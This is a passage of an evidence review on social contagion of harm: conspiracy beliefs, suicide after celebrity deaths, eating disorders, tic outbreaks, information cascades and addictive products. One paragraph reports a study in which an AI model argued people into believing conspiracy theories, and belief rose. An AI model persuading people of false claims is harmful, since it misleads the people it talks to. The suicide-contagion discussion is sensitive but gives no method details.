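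Most participants still believed afterwards. In the second experiment, average belief fell only from 80.5 to 65.9, and 23% of those who had leaned towards believing ended up leaning towards disbelief. Participants had also volunteered for a paid study, which gave them a reason to continue that believers outside the laboratory may not have.

The AI had less evidence to work with when the conspiracy theories were new. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within days of the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Discussing the theories with the AI reduced belief by about seven points more than a chat about something else, and by about six more than a list of the known facts. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about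 the gunman, the AI relied more on urging caution and asking questions. The lasting effects were mixed. People who had discussed the first attempt on Trump were less inclined to see a hidden truth behind a second one two months later. But about a month after people discussed Kirk's death, the conversations had made no significant difference to what they believed about a church shooting that had happened since.

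The same openness to argument can lead people into error. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants chose a theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. Belief rose when the AI argued for the theory. Telling the AI to stick to accurate information limited this effect, and so did a second conversation in which it corrected its false claims.

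## Suicide, eating disorders and illness that spread by example

Some harmful behaviour spreads by example alone, unlike conspiracy theories and prophecies, which make claims that people can dispute. After a famous person dies by suicide, the number of suicides rises. From 2019, some young people who had watched videos of someone with tics began to develop similar movements. They had not adopted a belief that could be corrected, and the movements brought them little or no benefit.

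### What else could cause a cluster

When several people in a town or school develop the same problem, one may have influenced another. They may instead share a cause, such as the closure of a factory. They may have been alike before they met, since unhappy people often make friends with each other. Or doctors and coroners may have started recording more of the cases that were always there.

A symptom can cluster among friends without spreading between them if pupils prone to it tend to befriend each other. Suppose that one pupil in ten is depressed, that depressed pupils have a 10% chance of developing the symptom in a year and other pupils a 1% chance, and that friends don't affect each other's risk. If pupils chose their friends at random, the friend of a pupil with the symptom would have a 1.9% chance of developing it too. If half of the depressed pupils' friends are also depressed, the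 chance is 3.6%. A researcher who only compared friends would see that the risk had nearly doubled and might mistake this for contagion.

If news of a suicide causes others, deaths should rise after the story and not before it, and the rise should be larger when there is more coverage and occur mainly where people saw it. If coroners are instead only relabelling other deaths as suicides, recorded accidents should fall by as much as recorded suicides rise.

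### Suicide in the news

The sociologist David Phillips ran tests of this kind in *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* (1974). He found that national suicides rose after 26 of 33 suicides reported on the front page of the *New York Times*. The rises were larger when a story got more publicity, and occurred mainly where newspapers had run it. Phillips called this the Werther effect, after the hero of Goethe's 1774 novel, whose suicide young men supposedly imitated. *Imitation and Suicide* (1984) extended his data to 1977 and found a similar rise, but suggested that the economy might explain it, because suicides increase in downturns, possibly including those of prominent people.

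The best summary of later research is a meta-analysis by Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*. In 14 studies, suicides rose by an average of 13% (plausible range 8% to 18%) after the media reported a celebrity's suicide, usually over about four weeks. Entertainers' deaths had a larger effect than those of other celebrities (17% against 8%). When the media reported how the celebrity had died, deaths by the same method rose by 30%.

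The true average is probably a little lower than 13%, because studies that found no effect seem to be missing from the published record. Three of the 14 studies were about the actor Robin Williams, and counting him once reduces the average to 10%. General coverage of suicide had no detectable effect, but the studies of it combined sensational reports with stories about recovery.

Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes (2018), in *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams*, counted 18,690 suicides in the United States from August 2014, when Williams died, to the end of December, compared with an expected 16,849. If the news had only hastened deaths that would have happened a few weeks later anyway, a drop in the autumn would have cancelled out the rise. But the total for the five months was about a tenth higher than expected.

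*Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* (Shaman, Kandula and colleagues, 2024) fitted an epidemic model to the same event, using death records and calls to the American crisis line, now 988. In the model, recent deaths can lead people to start thinking about suicide, and can make those already thinking about it more likely to act. After Williams's death, the first effect rose more than a thousandfold and the second about threefold, and both were back to normal after two weeks. The model assumes contagion exists, so it estimates the size of the effect but doesn't test whether there is one. It also uses calls to measure suicidal thoughts, although publicity for the crisis line can produce calls by itself.

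Shaman and colleagues assume that in ordinary times about one suicide in ten results from contagion. Each suicide would then lead to about 0.1 others on average, so a hundred deaths would lead to ten more, those ten to one more, and the chain would end. On these figures, imitation alone can't sustain suicide, and large rises require a story that reaches millions of people at once.

### A television drama and stories of recovery

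The evidence on fictional suicides is much weaker. The Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*, released in April 2017, is about a teenage girl's suicide. Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues reported that suicides among American boys aged 10 to 17 rose above the expected level for months after its release. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, accounted for an existing upward trend in boys' suicides and found that the rise in April was no larger than the rise in March, before the series came out. He found a small increase among girls in April, but it could have been chance.

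Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, replied that boys could identify with the girl's distress, and that publicity for the series had begun before its release. In *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020), Romer called it implausible that a trailer would do as much harm as the show, or that a story about a girl would affect only boys. The review *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* also lists a Canadian study that found 18% more suicides than expected among Ontarians under 30 in the nine months after the release. But Romer's argument about the American data is stronger, because a shared cause would produce a rise that starts before the release.

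Examples can also protect people. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who plans to kill himself until others talk him out of it. In 2017 the rapper Logic released a song named after a suicide crisis line's phone number, in which a caller decides to live. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2021) estimated that during the 34 days when the song got most attention, calls to the line were 6.9% higher than expected and suicides were 5.5% lower. In randomised trials, stories of recovery have slightly reduced suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people. These trials are stronger evidence of cause and effect than any study of news coverage, though they don't measure deaths.

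### Television comes to Fiji

Fijians traditionally admired large bodies and encouraged hearty appetites, and by the mid-1990s doctors had recorded only one case of anorexia in Fiji. Television reached the province of Nadroga in 1995. The psychiatrist and anthropologist Anne Becker and her colleagues surveyed girls at two secondary schools within a month of its arrival, and a new group at the same schools three years later.

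| | 1995 (63 girls) | 1998 (65 girls) |
|---|---|---|
| High score on a test of disordered eating | 12.7% | 29.2% |
| Purging to control weight | 0% | 11.3% |
| Binge eating | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Television at home | 41.3% | 70.8% |

By 1998, 74% of the girls felt too big or fat at least sometimes, although their average weight for height had barely changed. Of 30 girls who gave longer interviews, 83% said television had changed how they or their friends felt about their bodies.

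These numbers are small. The count of girls with high scores rose from eight to 19, and seven girls reported purging. A high score is not a diagnosis. Most importantly, the study had no comparison group without television, and Fiji was moving to a cash economy at the same time. In interviews, 40% of the girls connected losing weight with finding a job or being more useful at home. Television may have shown them what a successful working woman looked like, but they had a reason to care because the economy was changing.

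Becker (2011), in *Social network media exposure and adolescent eating pathology in Fiji*, found that girls whose friends had more exposure to media had 60% higher odds of serious symptoms of disordered eating, whatever their own exposure. This suggests that friends influence each other, though girls worried about their weight may also choose each other as friends. Lynda Boothroyd and colleagues (2020) studied Nicaraguan villages with different access to television and found that people who watched more preferred thinner women.

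Experiments suggest the effect depends on the person. Eric Stice and colleagues (2001) studied 219 American girls and gave some of them, chosen at random, a fashion magazine subscription for 15 months. The magazine made no difference on average, but it harmed girls who already felt bad about their bodies or had little support. Helen Thai and colleagues (2023) asked distressed young Canadians to limit social media to an hour a day for three weeks, and they felt better about their appearance than a group that carried on as usual. The participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers.

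### Le Roy and the tic videos

In *mass psychogenic illness*, symptoms with no physical cause spread through a group. The symptoms are real and involuntary. In the winter of 2011–12, 19 people at a school in Le Roy, New York, all but one of them adolescents, suddenly developed twitches and vocal outbursts (Gary, Shaw and McGuire, 2026, *A systematic review to characterize functional tic-like behaviors*). Some residents suspected pollution, but investigators found no environmental cause, and the state health department concluded that it was mass psychogenic illness. Experts suspected that intense media attention had made the symptoms worse.

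Until recently, researchers thought such outbreaks needed face-to-face contact. In February 2019 a young German with tics started a YouTube channel called *Gewitter im Kopf* ("thunderstorm in the head"), which gained a million subscribers in under three months. Psychiatric Times' *Tourette's or Mass Sociogenic Illness* quotes doctors in Hannover who saw the first patients with similar symptoms four months after the launch.

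Fremer, Szejko and colleagues (2022), in *Mass social media-induced illness presenting with Tourette-like behavior*, examined 32 patients. Ordinary tics usually begin in early childhood with small movements such as blinking. In 27 of the patients, the symptoms began abruptly, typically at age 17, and included throwing food, insulting relatives and shouting whole phrases. Their symptoms largely matched the YouTuber's. Seven patients shouted "Pommes" (French fries), as he did, which stress or better diagnosis can't easily explain. The pandemic can't have started the outbreak either, because 19 of the 32 had fallen ill before it reached Germany.

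The clinic had selected these patients partly because they had watched the channel, so their viewing is not independent evidence. The connection was looser in a British series of 105 patients that Gary and colleagues review, where about half had seen tic-related content. In *A Call for Caution*, Conelea, Bervoets and colleagues (2022) argue that people with ordinary Tourette syndrome also imitate what they see and hear, and that doctors have a long history of dismissing women's neurological symptoms as hysteria. They are right that the boundary is blurred, since 15 of the 32 German patients also had Tourette syndrome. But this overlap doesn't explain why so many patients suddenly developed the same unusual symptoms.

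Most patients got better. *Long-Term Follow-Up of Patients with Mass Social Media-Induced Illness* (Hartung, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) followed up 30 of the Hannover clinic's patients after about two years. Seven had recovered completely, 19 had improved and none was worse. Cutting down on social media made no clear difference to recovery. *Time is ticking for TikTok tics* (Tomczak, Worhach and colleagues, 2024) found that tics had improved a lot in 44 of 56 patients in Boston, whatever treatment they received. But 16 were still at least moderately impaired, and some had other symptoms without a physical cause, such as seizures.

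### Creating distress or giving it a form

The Boston cases suggest that the videos gave a form to existing distress. Nearly all the patients had an anxiety disorder, and for some the distress outlasted the tics. The historian Edward Shorter argued in *From Paralysis to Fatigue* (1992) that every period has a "symptom pool", a stock of symptoms that people recognise as real illness. Unhappy people unconsciously draw on it because a recognised symptom brings help that vague misery may not.

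Anorexia in Hong Kong shows how the symptoms of an illness can change. When the psychiatrist Sing Lee and colleagues (1993) described 70 patients there, more than half did not fear being fat, although Western doctors regarded that fear as central to the illness. They often said they felt bloated or had no appetite. In the following years, as the Western picture of the illness became familiar, more patients reported a fear of fatness. A Hong Kong clinic also saw about twice as many patients with eating disorders in the decade after 1997 as in the decade before, so the Western picture may have increased the number of cases as well as changing their symptoms.

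Taking away one way of expressing distress would reduce the number of people suffering if the culture creates distress, but not if it only shapes it. By this test, the tic videos probably shaped distress more than they created it. Images of thin women probably created some distress in Fiji, because girls there came to dislike bodies that their mothers admired. Celebrity suicides are a mixed case. Most people who kill themselves after one were probably already in crisis, but the total number of suicides rises, so the news does more than change how people die.

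Giving distress a new form can itself do great harm. A suicidal crisis often passes, but someone who dies during it cannot recover. Even the tics led to unnecessary treatment, since 20 of the 32 German patients had taken medication for tics before getting the right diagnosis.

### What Austrian editors changed

Suicides on Vienna's subway rose sharply in the mid-1980s, and newspapers covered them dramatically. In 1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention gave journalists guidelines for less sensational reporting, and coverage changed markedly. Elmar Etzersdorfer and Gernot Sonneck (1998) reported that subway suicides and attempts fell by more than 80% between the first and second halves of that year and stayed low for years. A drop that lasts this long is hard to explain as a chance fall from an unusual peak.

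This correction has the most striking result in the field, but the result has been hard to repeat. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies from 11 countries. After guidelines came out, news items were a third more likely to leave out the method, but no less likely to feature suicide prominently. Only three studies looked at deaths. Together they found 3% fewer suicides, but the data were consistent with anything from 16% fewer to 11% more. Austria had the largest fall, which was clearest in regions where journalists worked closely with the guidelines' writers. Results were worse in Canada, where some journalists opposed the guidelines.

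The suicide figures after Robin Williams's death are also hard to reconcile with the idea that reporting guidelines prevent suicides. According to *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, suicides rose by about 10% in Canada and Australia, where campaigners had persuaded journalists to report suicide more carefully. Shaman and colleagues note that England and Wales had no significant rise, although critics accused British journalists of sensationalising the story.

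Vienna shows that a society can notice this kind of harm and act on it with little effort, but the conditions there were unusually good. The deaths happened in one place where officials counted them, the rise was steep enough to see, and a few editors controlled the coverage. The people at risk didn't have to recognise or resist the influence. By contrast, the tic videos reached viewers without passing through an editor, and doctors noticed the pattern only when patients arrived at their clinics.

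## How sensible people copy one another into bad choices

People can also pick up harmful behaviour by choosing to copy others, unlike the teenagers who developed tics after watching videos. They often have good reason to copy, because other people's choices are evidence of what those people know. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that most people in a population can make the wrong choice even when everyone reasons correctly from this evidence. The economist Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model in the same year.

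### How two farmers can decide for everyone

Suppose farmers decide one after another whether to plant a new seed, which is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each farmer has tested a little of it at home, and each test has a 70% chance of being right. Farmers can see what earlier farmers planted, but not how their tests turned out. They all want a good crop, and none of them cares about fitting in.

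Ruth chooses first, so she follows her test. Suppose it went well and she plants the new seed. Sam can tell from her field that her test went well. If his did too, he plants the seed. If his went badly, the two tests cancel out and he tosses a coin. If he plants it, Tess sees two fields of the new seed. Ruth's test certainly went well and Sam's probably did, so even if Tess's own test went badly, the new seed has a 57% chance of being better, and she plants it.

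Tess would have planted the seed whatever her test showed, so the next farmer learns nothing from her choice. Like her, he has only Ruth's and Sam's choices and his own test to go on, so he plants the seed too, as does everyone after him. This is an *information cascade*, a run of choices in which each person sensibly copies earlier people and ignores their own private evidence. If Ruth and Sam had made opposite choices, those choices would have cancelled out and Tess would have relied on her own test, as Ruth did.

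If the seed really is better, the first two farmers can leave the others in three situations.

| Choices of the first two farmers | Chance | What the others do |
|---|---|---|
| Both plant it | 59.5% | Everyone plants it |
| Both refuse it | 19.5% | Everyone refuses it |
| One plants it and one refuses | 21% | The next two farmers start again |

Sooner or later a pair agrees, and the chance that they agree on the right choice is 59.5 ÷ (59.5 + 19.5), or about 75%. For a test that is right with probability p, the general formula is

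p(p + 1) ÷ [2(1 − p + p²)]

The herd is therefore wrong about 25% of the time, whether it contains a hundred farmers or a million. A farmer who ignored the neighbours would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying is sensible but helps only a little.

Sharing test results would help far more. If farmers compared results and went with the majority, they would get the right answer 92% of the time with 11 tests and 97% with 21. But once a cascade starts, the later farmers' results stay private. A farmer could reveal a bad result by refusing the seed, but that would mean making what looks like the worse choice in order to help the neighbours.

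If undecided farmers always followed their own tests instead of tossing a coin, two matching fields would be better evidence, and the herd would be wrong only about 16% of the time. In a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out that a little overconfidence can help a group for this reason. A slightly better-informed leader can hurt it. If everyone knows that Ruth's test is right 71% of the time, Sam copies her whatever his own test shows, and the herd is right only 71% of the time. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from following their seniors.

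Cascades are also less likely when people can choose how much to commit. A doubtful farmer might plant the seed on a small part of his land, and the neighbours could learn something from the size of the plot. In Banerjee's model people have many options, but choosing one close to the right one earns nothing, so they still copy each other exactly.

### Why a small piece of news can break a cascade

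A thousand fields of the new seed are no better evidence than Ruth's and Sam's fields alone. Suppose someone now publishes one bad result, from a test no more accurate than any farmer's own. The chance that the seed is better falls from 75% to 57%. A farmer whose own test also went badly puts it at 36% and refuses the seed. Farmers' choices depend on their own tests again, so a mistaken herd can reverse course.

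Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much public evidence helps when private tests are right 75% of the time. Without any public evidence, the thousandth person has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade. An average of one public result per thousand people raises that chance to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. By contrast, a norm enforced by punishment usually gets harder to break as more people follow it.

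### Coloured balls in the laboratory

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested the model with two urns containing different mixtures of balls. Six participants each drew a ball privately, which pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time, and then took turns guessing which urn was in use. They heard the earlier guesses before making their own and earned money for being right. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the theory predicted them.

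But participants copied less than the theory assumes. When their own ball contradicted the cascade, they followed the ball more than a quarter of the time. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the rule of following one's own signal explained choices in their experiment much better than correct reasoning about probabilities.

This makes a large difference in longer queues. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment with 20 or 40 people per round. A cascade formed and lasted to the end in only 17 of 206 rounds with 20 people and 8 of 116 rounds with 40. In 84% of the breaks, the person responsible had drawn a ball that contradicted the cascade, so later players were right to take notice. After a wrong cascade broke, the next one was correct more than 21% of the time, while after a correct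 cascade broke, the next one was wrong less than 6% of the time.

Permanent herds like those in the model are therefore rare when people have weak private evidence and trust it a little too much. But in one extra session, where the private draws were right three-quarters of the time, cascades lasted in 28 of 30 rounds. Outside the laboratory, people may also give other people's choices too much weight, because they rarely know how many of those people were copying too.

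### The same songs in eight worlds

We usually can't tell whether a hit succeeded through quality or early luck, because history happens only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got round this by creating several histories. They offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, who could listen to, rate and download them. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others belonged to one of eight separate "worlds", and could also see how often people in their own world had downloaded each song.

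In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose independently. Success also varied more between worlds than between groups of independent listeners. Both effects grew in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but beyond that, much of a song's success was luck. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th among independent listeners, first in one world and 40th in another.

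In 2008 Salganik and Watts reported a follow-up in which they secretly inverted the popularity ranking. Most songs that falsely appeared popular became more popular as a result. The very best songs eventually recovered, but people downloaded fewer songs overall, so the false ranking seems to have discouraged some of them from trying music they would have liked. A disappointing download does almost no harm, though, and listeners might be more careful about choosing a medicine.

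In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tried the same kind of deception on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. They randomly gave some of 101,281 comments a false first vote. A false up-vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and raised its final score by 25% on average. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says the false votes changed at least some readers' opinions, since there was little sign that they had merely attracted more generous voters.

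False down-votes had no lasting effect on average, because other readers corrected them. MIT News reports that false up-votes led to more up-votes for stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not for those about economics or IT. The bias towards praise may be specific to that site, whose users already tended to vote comments up.

### Remedies that stay on display

In the remedy model described earlier, useless treatments can spread more than good ones because the people using them stay sick longer and keep using them where others can see. Tanaka and colleagues argue that selfish memes are a poor explanation for such treatments, since that explanation would require people to prefer remedies that don't work.

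Good remedies can also disappear by chance. In the simplest version of the model, a remedy that starts with one person has an even chance of dying out, even if each user converts two others on average. A treatment that prevents relapses has a further disadvantage, because its users have fewer occasions to demonstrate it. By contrast, a useless way of finding food quickly loses its followers, because hunger comes back every day and goes away only if people eat.

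People who talk about their treatments can mislead others even if they are honest. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* compared Amazon reviews of a diet with results from clinical trials. After six months, 93% of the reviewers reported losing at least 10 kilograms, compared with 27% of the people in the trials. The disappointed dieters probably didn't bother to write reviews.

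Tonsillectomy was a medical fad of the twentieth century. Surgeons removed the tonsils of millions of children, usually without good reason, and some of the children died. An official British committee called the operation a "routine prophylactic ritual for no particular reason and with no particular result". Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that doctors were copying each other on weak evidence. In England in 1938, some regions had half the national rate of tonsillectomy and others had three times that rate, and nobody could find a cause except local medical opinion.

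A 1934 study by the American Child Health Association shows the same thing. Of 1,000 New York schoolchildren, 611 had already had their tonsils removed. Doctors examined the other 389 and recommended the operation for 174. Different doctors then examined the remaining 215 and recommended it for 99. A third group of doctors examined the last 116 and recommended it for 51. Each time, the doctors chose about 45% of the children, as if they knew how many ought to need surgery and only had to decide which ones.

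Copying wasn't the only cause, since surgeons also earned money from the operation. Patients couldn't correct the mistake by stopping the treatment, as they can in the remedy model, because a tonsillectomy is permanent. Most children also get fewer sore throats as they grow up, so parents had reason to think the operation had worked. Trials that Jack Paradise and colleagues published in 1984 found that it did help children with severe, repeated infections, though many children who didn't have the operation also improved.

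### Norms that most people privately reject

The farmers in a mistaken cascade believe they are making the right choice. People can also follow a norm they dislike because they think everyone else supports it. The economist Timur Kuran calls this *preference falsification*, misrepresenting what you want because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that it hides information as well as opinions. If critics keep quiet, other people never hear their arguments, and people in a later generation may sincerely accept a norm that their grandparents only pretended to support.

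Kuran also explains why such a norm can collapse suddenly. Imagine ten villagers who all dislike a custom. One will object alone, and two will object once two others have. The next six need three, four, five, six, seven and eight objectors respectively, and the last will never object. At first only one person objects. But if one of the two who need two objectors becomes slightly braver and needs only one, she joins in, and the others follow until nine are objecting. An outsider would have seen almost no warning. Kuran cites a survey from a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

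Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) measured a hidden disagreement of this kind in Saudi Arabia, where husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives worked. They surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same neighbourhood. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average the men guessed that only 63% of their group would agree.

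The researchers then told half the men the true figure for their group. All the men could choose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the informed men, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others' wives. The two groups did not clearly differ in how many wives had such a job.

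Some men may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But in a separate test that concealed individual answers, roughly four in five still supported women working. The study also asked about husbands' wishes. Most of the harm from the men's mistake about each other had fallen on women.

### What lets a mistake last

Copying can spread a poor choice without making it permanent. In a New Mexico village, 60% of 84 growers had taken up a hybrid corn by 1947 because it yielded three times as much as the old kind. Two years later only 3% still grew it, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse. They ate the corn themselves, and each could go back to the old seed without asking anyone.

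Tonsillectomy lasted for decades because no parent could see how a child would have done without it. Finding out required controlled trials, which a single family can't run. The Saudi husbands already knew their own opinions and lacked only a safe way to learn each other's. In both cases, somebody had to collect evidence from many people and publish it. A mistake can last much longer if the only people able to do that are making money from the mistake or would lose power if it ended.

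## Products that exploit evolved tastes

Companies can profit from a harmful product for years and keep redesigning it to make it harder to resist. Experiments on birds show why this can work. A herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent brings up food. Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck (1950) showed chicks various models to find out what set off the pecking. A long, thin bill drew more pecks than a normal one, as Hailman notes in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*. A thin red rod with three white bands, which looks nothing like a gull, also drew more pecks than a real bill.

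The rod is a *supernormal stimulus*, an artificial stimulus that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural one does. The chicks' preference does no harm in the wild, because no parent looks like a striped rod. The psychologist Deirdre Barrett applied the idea to people in *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010). Sweetness once led our ancestors to ripe fruit, which was so scarce that eating all they found was good for them. Manufacturers can now supply sweetness without any energy, as in a diet drink, or with so much energy that it does harm. Researchers call this poor fit between an evolved taste and a new environment *evolutionary mismatch*.

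A mismatch is not always bad for people. Contraception lets people satisfy an evolved desire for sex without producing the children that made the desire useful to genes, and most people who use it do so for that reason.

Some products drift towards a supernormal stimulus without anyone planning it. Robert Hinde and L. A. Barden (1985) measured teddy bears from different decades and found that their foreheads had grown larger and their snouts shorter, like a baby's. Shops had presumably restocked whichever bears sold. Other companies deliberately search for the best stimulus. The journalist Michael Moss reports in *Salt Sugar Fat* (2013) that the makers of Dr Pepper tested 61 formulas in 3,904 tastings to develop a new flavour. In both cases, the company learns what sells within weeks, but it may take decades for customers to learn how the product affects them.

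### Ultra-processed food

Ultra-processed foods are industrial products such as soft drinks and packaged snacks, usually made with ingredients not found in home kitchens. Kevin Hall and colleagues (2019) had 20 adults live in a research ward for 28 days, eating ultra-processed meals for two weeks and unprocessed meals for the other two, in random order. The two menus offered the same amounts of calories, sugar, fibre and salt, and participants could eat as much as they liked. *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes* reports that people ate about 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, and that they lost 0.9 kilograms on the unprocessed diet.

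Participants rated the two diets as equally pleasant, so taste doesn't seem to explain why they ate more on the ultra-processed one. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* suggests that the reasons are how fast people eat such food and how many calories are in each bite. The diets had the same energy density when drinks were included, but without drinks, the ultra-processed food had nearly twice as many calories per gram.

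Later trials found smaller effects. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (2025), 55 adults in England tried both kinds of diet for eight weeks each, with both following official nutrition advice. They lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* (2026) describes a trial in which 43 young men living at home took in about the same energy on both diets but lost weight only on the less processed one. However, nobody checked objectively whether they kept to their diet.

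These trials are good evidence that ultra-processed food makes it easier to overeat, at least for a few weeks. They are weaker evidence for the comparison with Tinbergen's rod, because people ate more of the ultra-processed food without liking it any better. The extra calories are also hard to defend as extra pleasure if each meal was no more enjoyable.

### Cigarettes

Nicotine acts directly on the brain, including the system through which people learn which actions are worth repeating. It doesn't appeal to an evolved taste as sugar does, and most people dislike their first cigarette.

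Pipe and cigar smoke was usually too harsh to inhale deeply. Curing tobacco with heat made the smoke mild enough to draw into the lungs, and nicotine inhaled this way reaches the brain in seconds. Machines began mass-producing cigarettes in the 1880s, and companies later learned to control the nicotine dose. In 2006 the American judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major companies had designed cigarettes to create and sustain addiction while publicly denying it. They had also sold "light" cigarettes with tiny holes in the filter that diluted the smoke in testing machines, but smokers covered the holes with their fingers or inhaled harder.

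Richard Doll, Richard Peto and colleagues (2004) followed male British doctors for fifty years and found that lifelong smokers died about ten years earlier than men who never smoked. Smoking kills about half of those who don't quit. This is still far below the level of harm that would stop smoking from spreading, because most of the people it kills smoke in front of others for decades first.

### Gambling machines and video feeds

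Animals and people persist at activities with unpredictable rewards, which makes sense when they are looking for food. A stream without fish today may have some tomorrow, and someone who keeps trying may learn where to look. Someone who keeps playing a slot machine has nothing to learn, because each spin is independent of the last.

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years with machine gamblers and designers in Las Vegas for *Addiction by Design* (2012). Many gamblers told her they no longer cared much about winning and played to stay in a trance they called "the zone". Modern machines let people bet on many lines at once, so someone can bet a dollar and get 20 cents back. The player has lost 80 cents, but the machine flashes and plays music as it would for a win. Mike Dixon and colleagues (2010) found that players' bodies reacted to these losses much as they did to real wins.

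Designers who test gambling machines by revenue can end up favouring the most harmful ones. Suppose 100 players each spend $10 on one machine, for a total of $1,000. On another, 95 players spend $8 each and five spend $200 each, for a total of $1,760. The company will keep the second machine, even though most players like it less and it may ruin the other five. In 2010 Australia's Productivity Commission estimated that problem gamblers, at most about 1% of adults, accounted for around 40% of the money spent on gambling machines.

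Like a slot machine, a short-video feed offers an unpredictable reward, since the next video may be dull or very funny. But swiping is free, and the feed adapts to each viewer, which a slot machine in a casino mostly can't do. The more videos about dieting someone watches, the more the feed will show.

### Does buying something show that it benefits you?

Many smokers buy cigarettes because they crave them, even though they want to quit. In 2022, about two-thirds of American smokers told the government's health survey that they wanted to quit, but fewer than one in ten had managed it in the past year. This conflicts with economists' usual assumption that people buy what is good for them by their own standards.

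Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, measured this gap for social media among about 2,000 American adults in 2020. Some received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their daily phone use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day and was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, which suggests that using social media now makes people use it more later. Others received an app that let them set daily limits. They had no financial reason to use it, and people without self-control problems would have no need to restrict themselves in advance, but the app reduced their use by about 22 minutes a day.

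From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The figure depends on their economic model, but it suggests both that these problems are substantial and that people would still choose to spend about two-thirds of their current time on these apps without them.

Purchases can also be misleading when a product harms people who don't use it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked how much students would pay, or want to be paid, if the other students at their university gave it up too. The answers could affect what happened, so students had a reason to be honest.

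In the 2023 version of the paper, the average TikTok user wanted $59 to quit alone but would have paid $28 for everyone to quit together. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. Compared with a campus where nobody uses TikTok, students are $28 worse off when everyone uses it and $87 worse off ($28 plus $59) when they alone don't. So it makes sense for each student to stay, and the company can cite their use as proof that they value it. Families who bound their daughters' feet may have faced a similar choice.

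Students' answers about a four-week break can't show what adults would want permanently. Some students may also have been expressing disapproval of social media more than predicting their own experience. But the results still show why a user's unwillingness to leave is poor evidence that the product has made them better off.

### The case for enjoying things

Pleasure counts as a benefit by the standard of experienced welfare. Someone who likes ice cream isn't making a mistake just because the taste for fat evolved when food was scarce. Critics who call a popular pleasure exploitative may simply dislike it, and they are often richer and better educated than the people who enjoy it.

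People also adapt. In 1830 the average American adult drank about seven gallons of pure alcohol a year. The historian W. J. Rorabaugh describes in *The Alcoholic Republic* (1979) how consumption fell by more than half in the following decades, as millions joined the temperance movement.

Many past alarms look exaggerated. Eighteenth-century writers warned that novels were giving young women a reading fever. Later critics expected television to damage children's minds, but Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2008) found no sign of this. Television reached some American cities years before others, and children who had it before starting school did no worse on tests as teenagers, and perhaps slightly better. The psychologist Amy Orben (2020) argues that each new technology sets off a similar panic, and that researchers start from scratch each time.

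But some alarms were right. King James I of England wrote in 1604 that smoking was dangerous to the lungs, and good evidence proved him correct more than three centuries later. Past alarms are therefore a reason to ask for evidence about each product, and that evidence is much stronger for cigarettes and gambling machines than for social media.

### How smoking declined

Smokers could hardly discover the danger for themselves, because lung cancer usually appeared decades after they had started. In 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States compared hospital patients with and without lung cancer and found that heavy smoking was far more common among those with the disease. In January 1954 American tobacco companies responded with an advertisement, printed in more than 400 newspapers, that questioned the evidence and promised more research.

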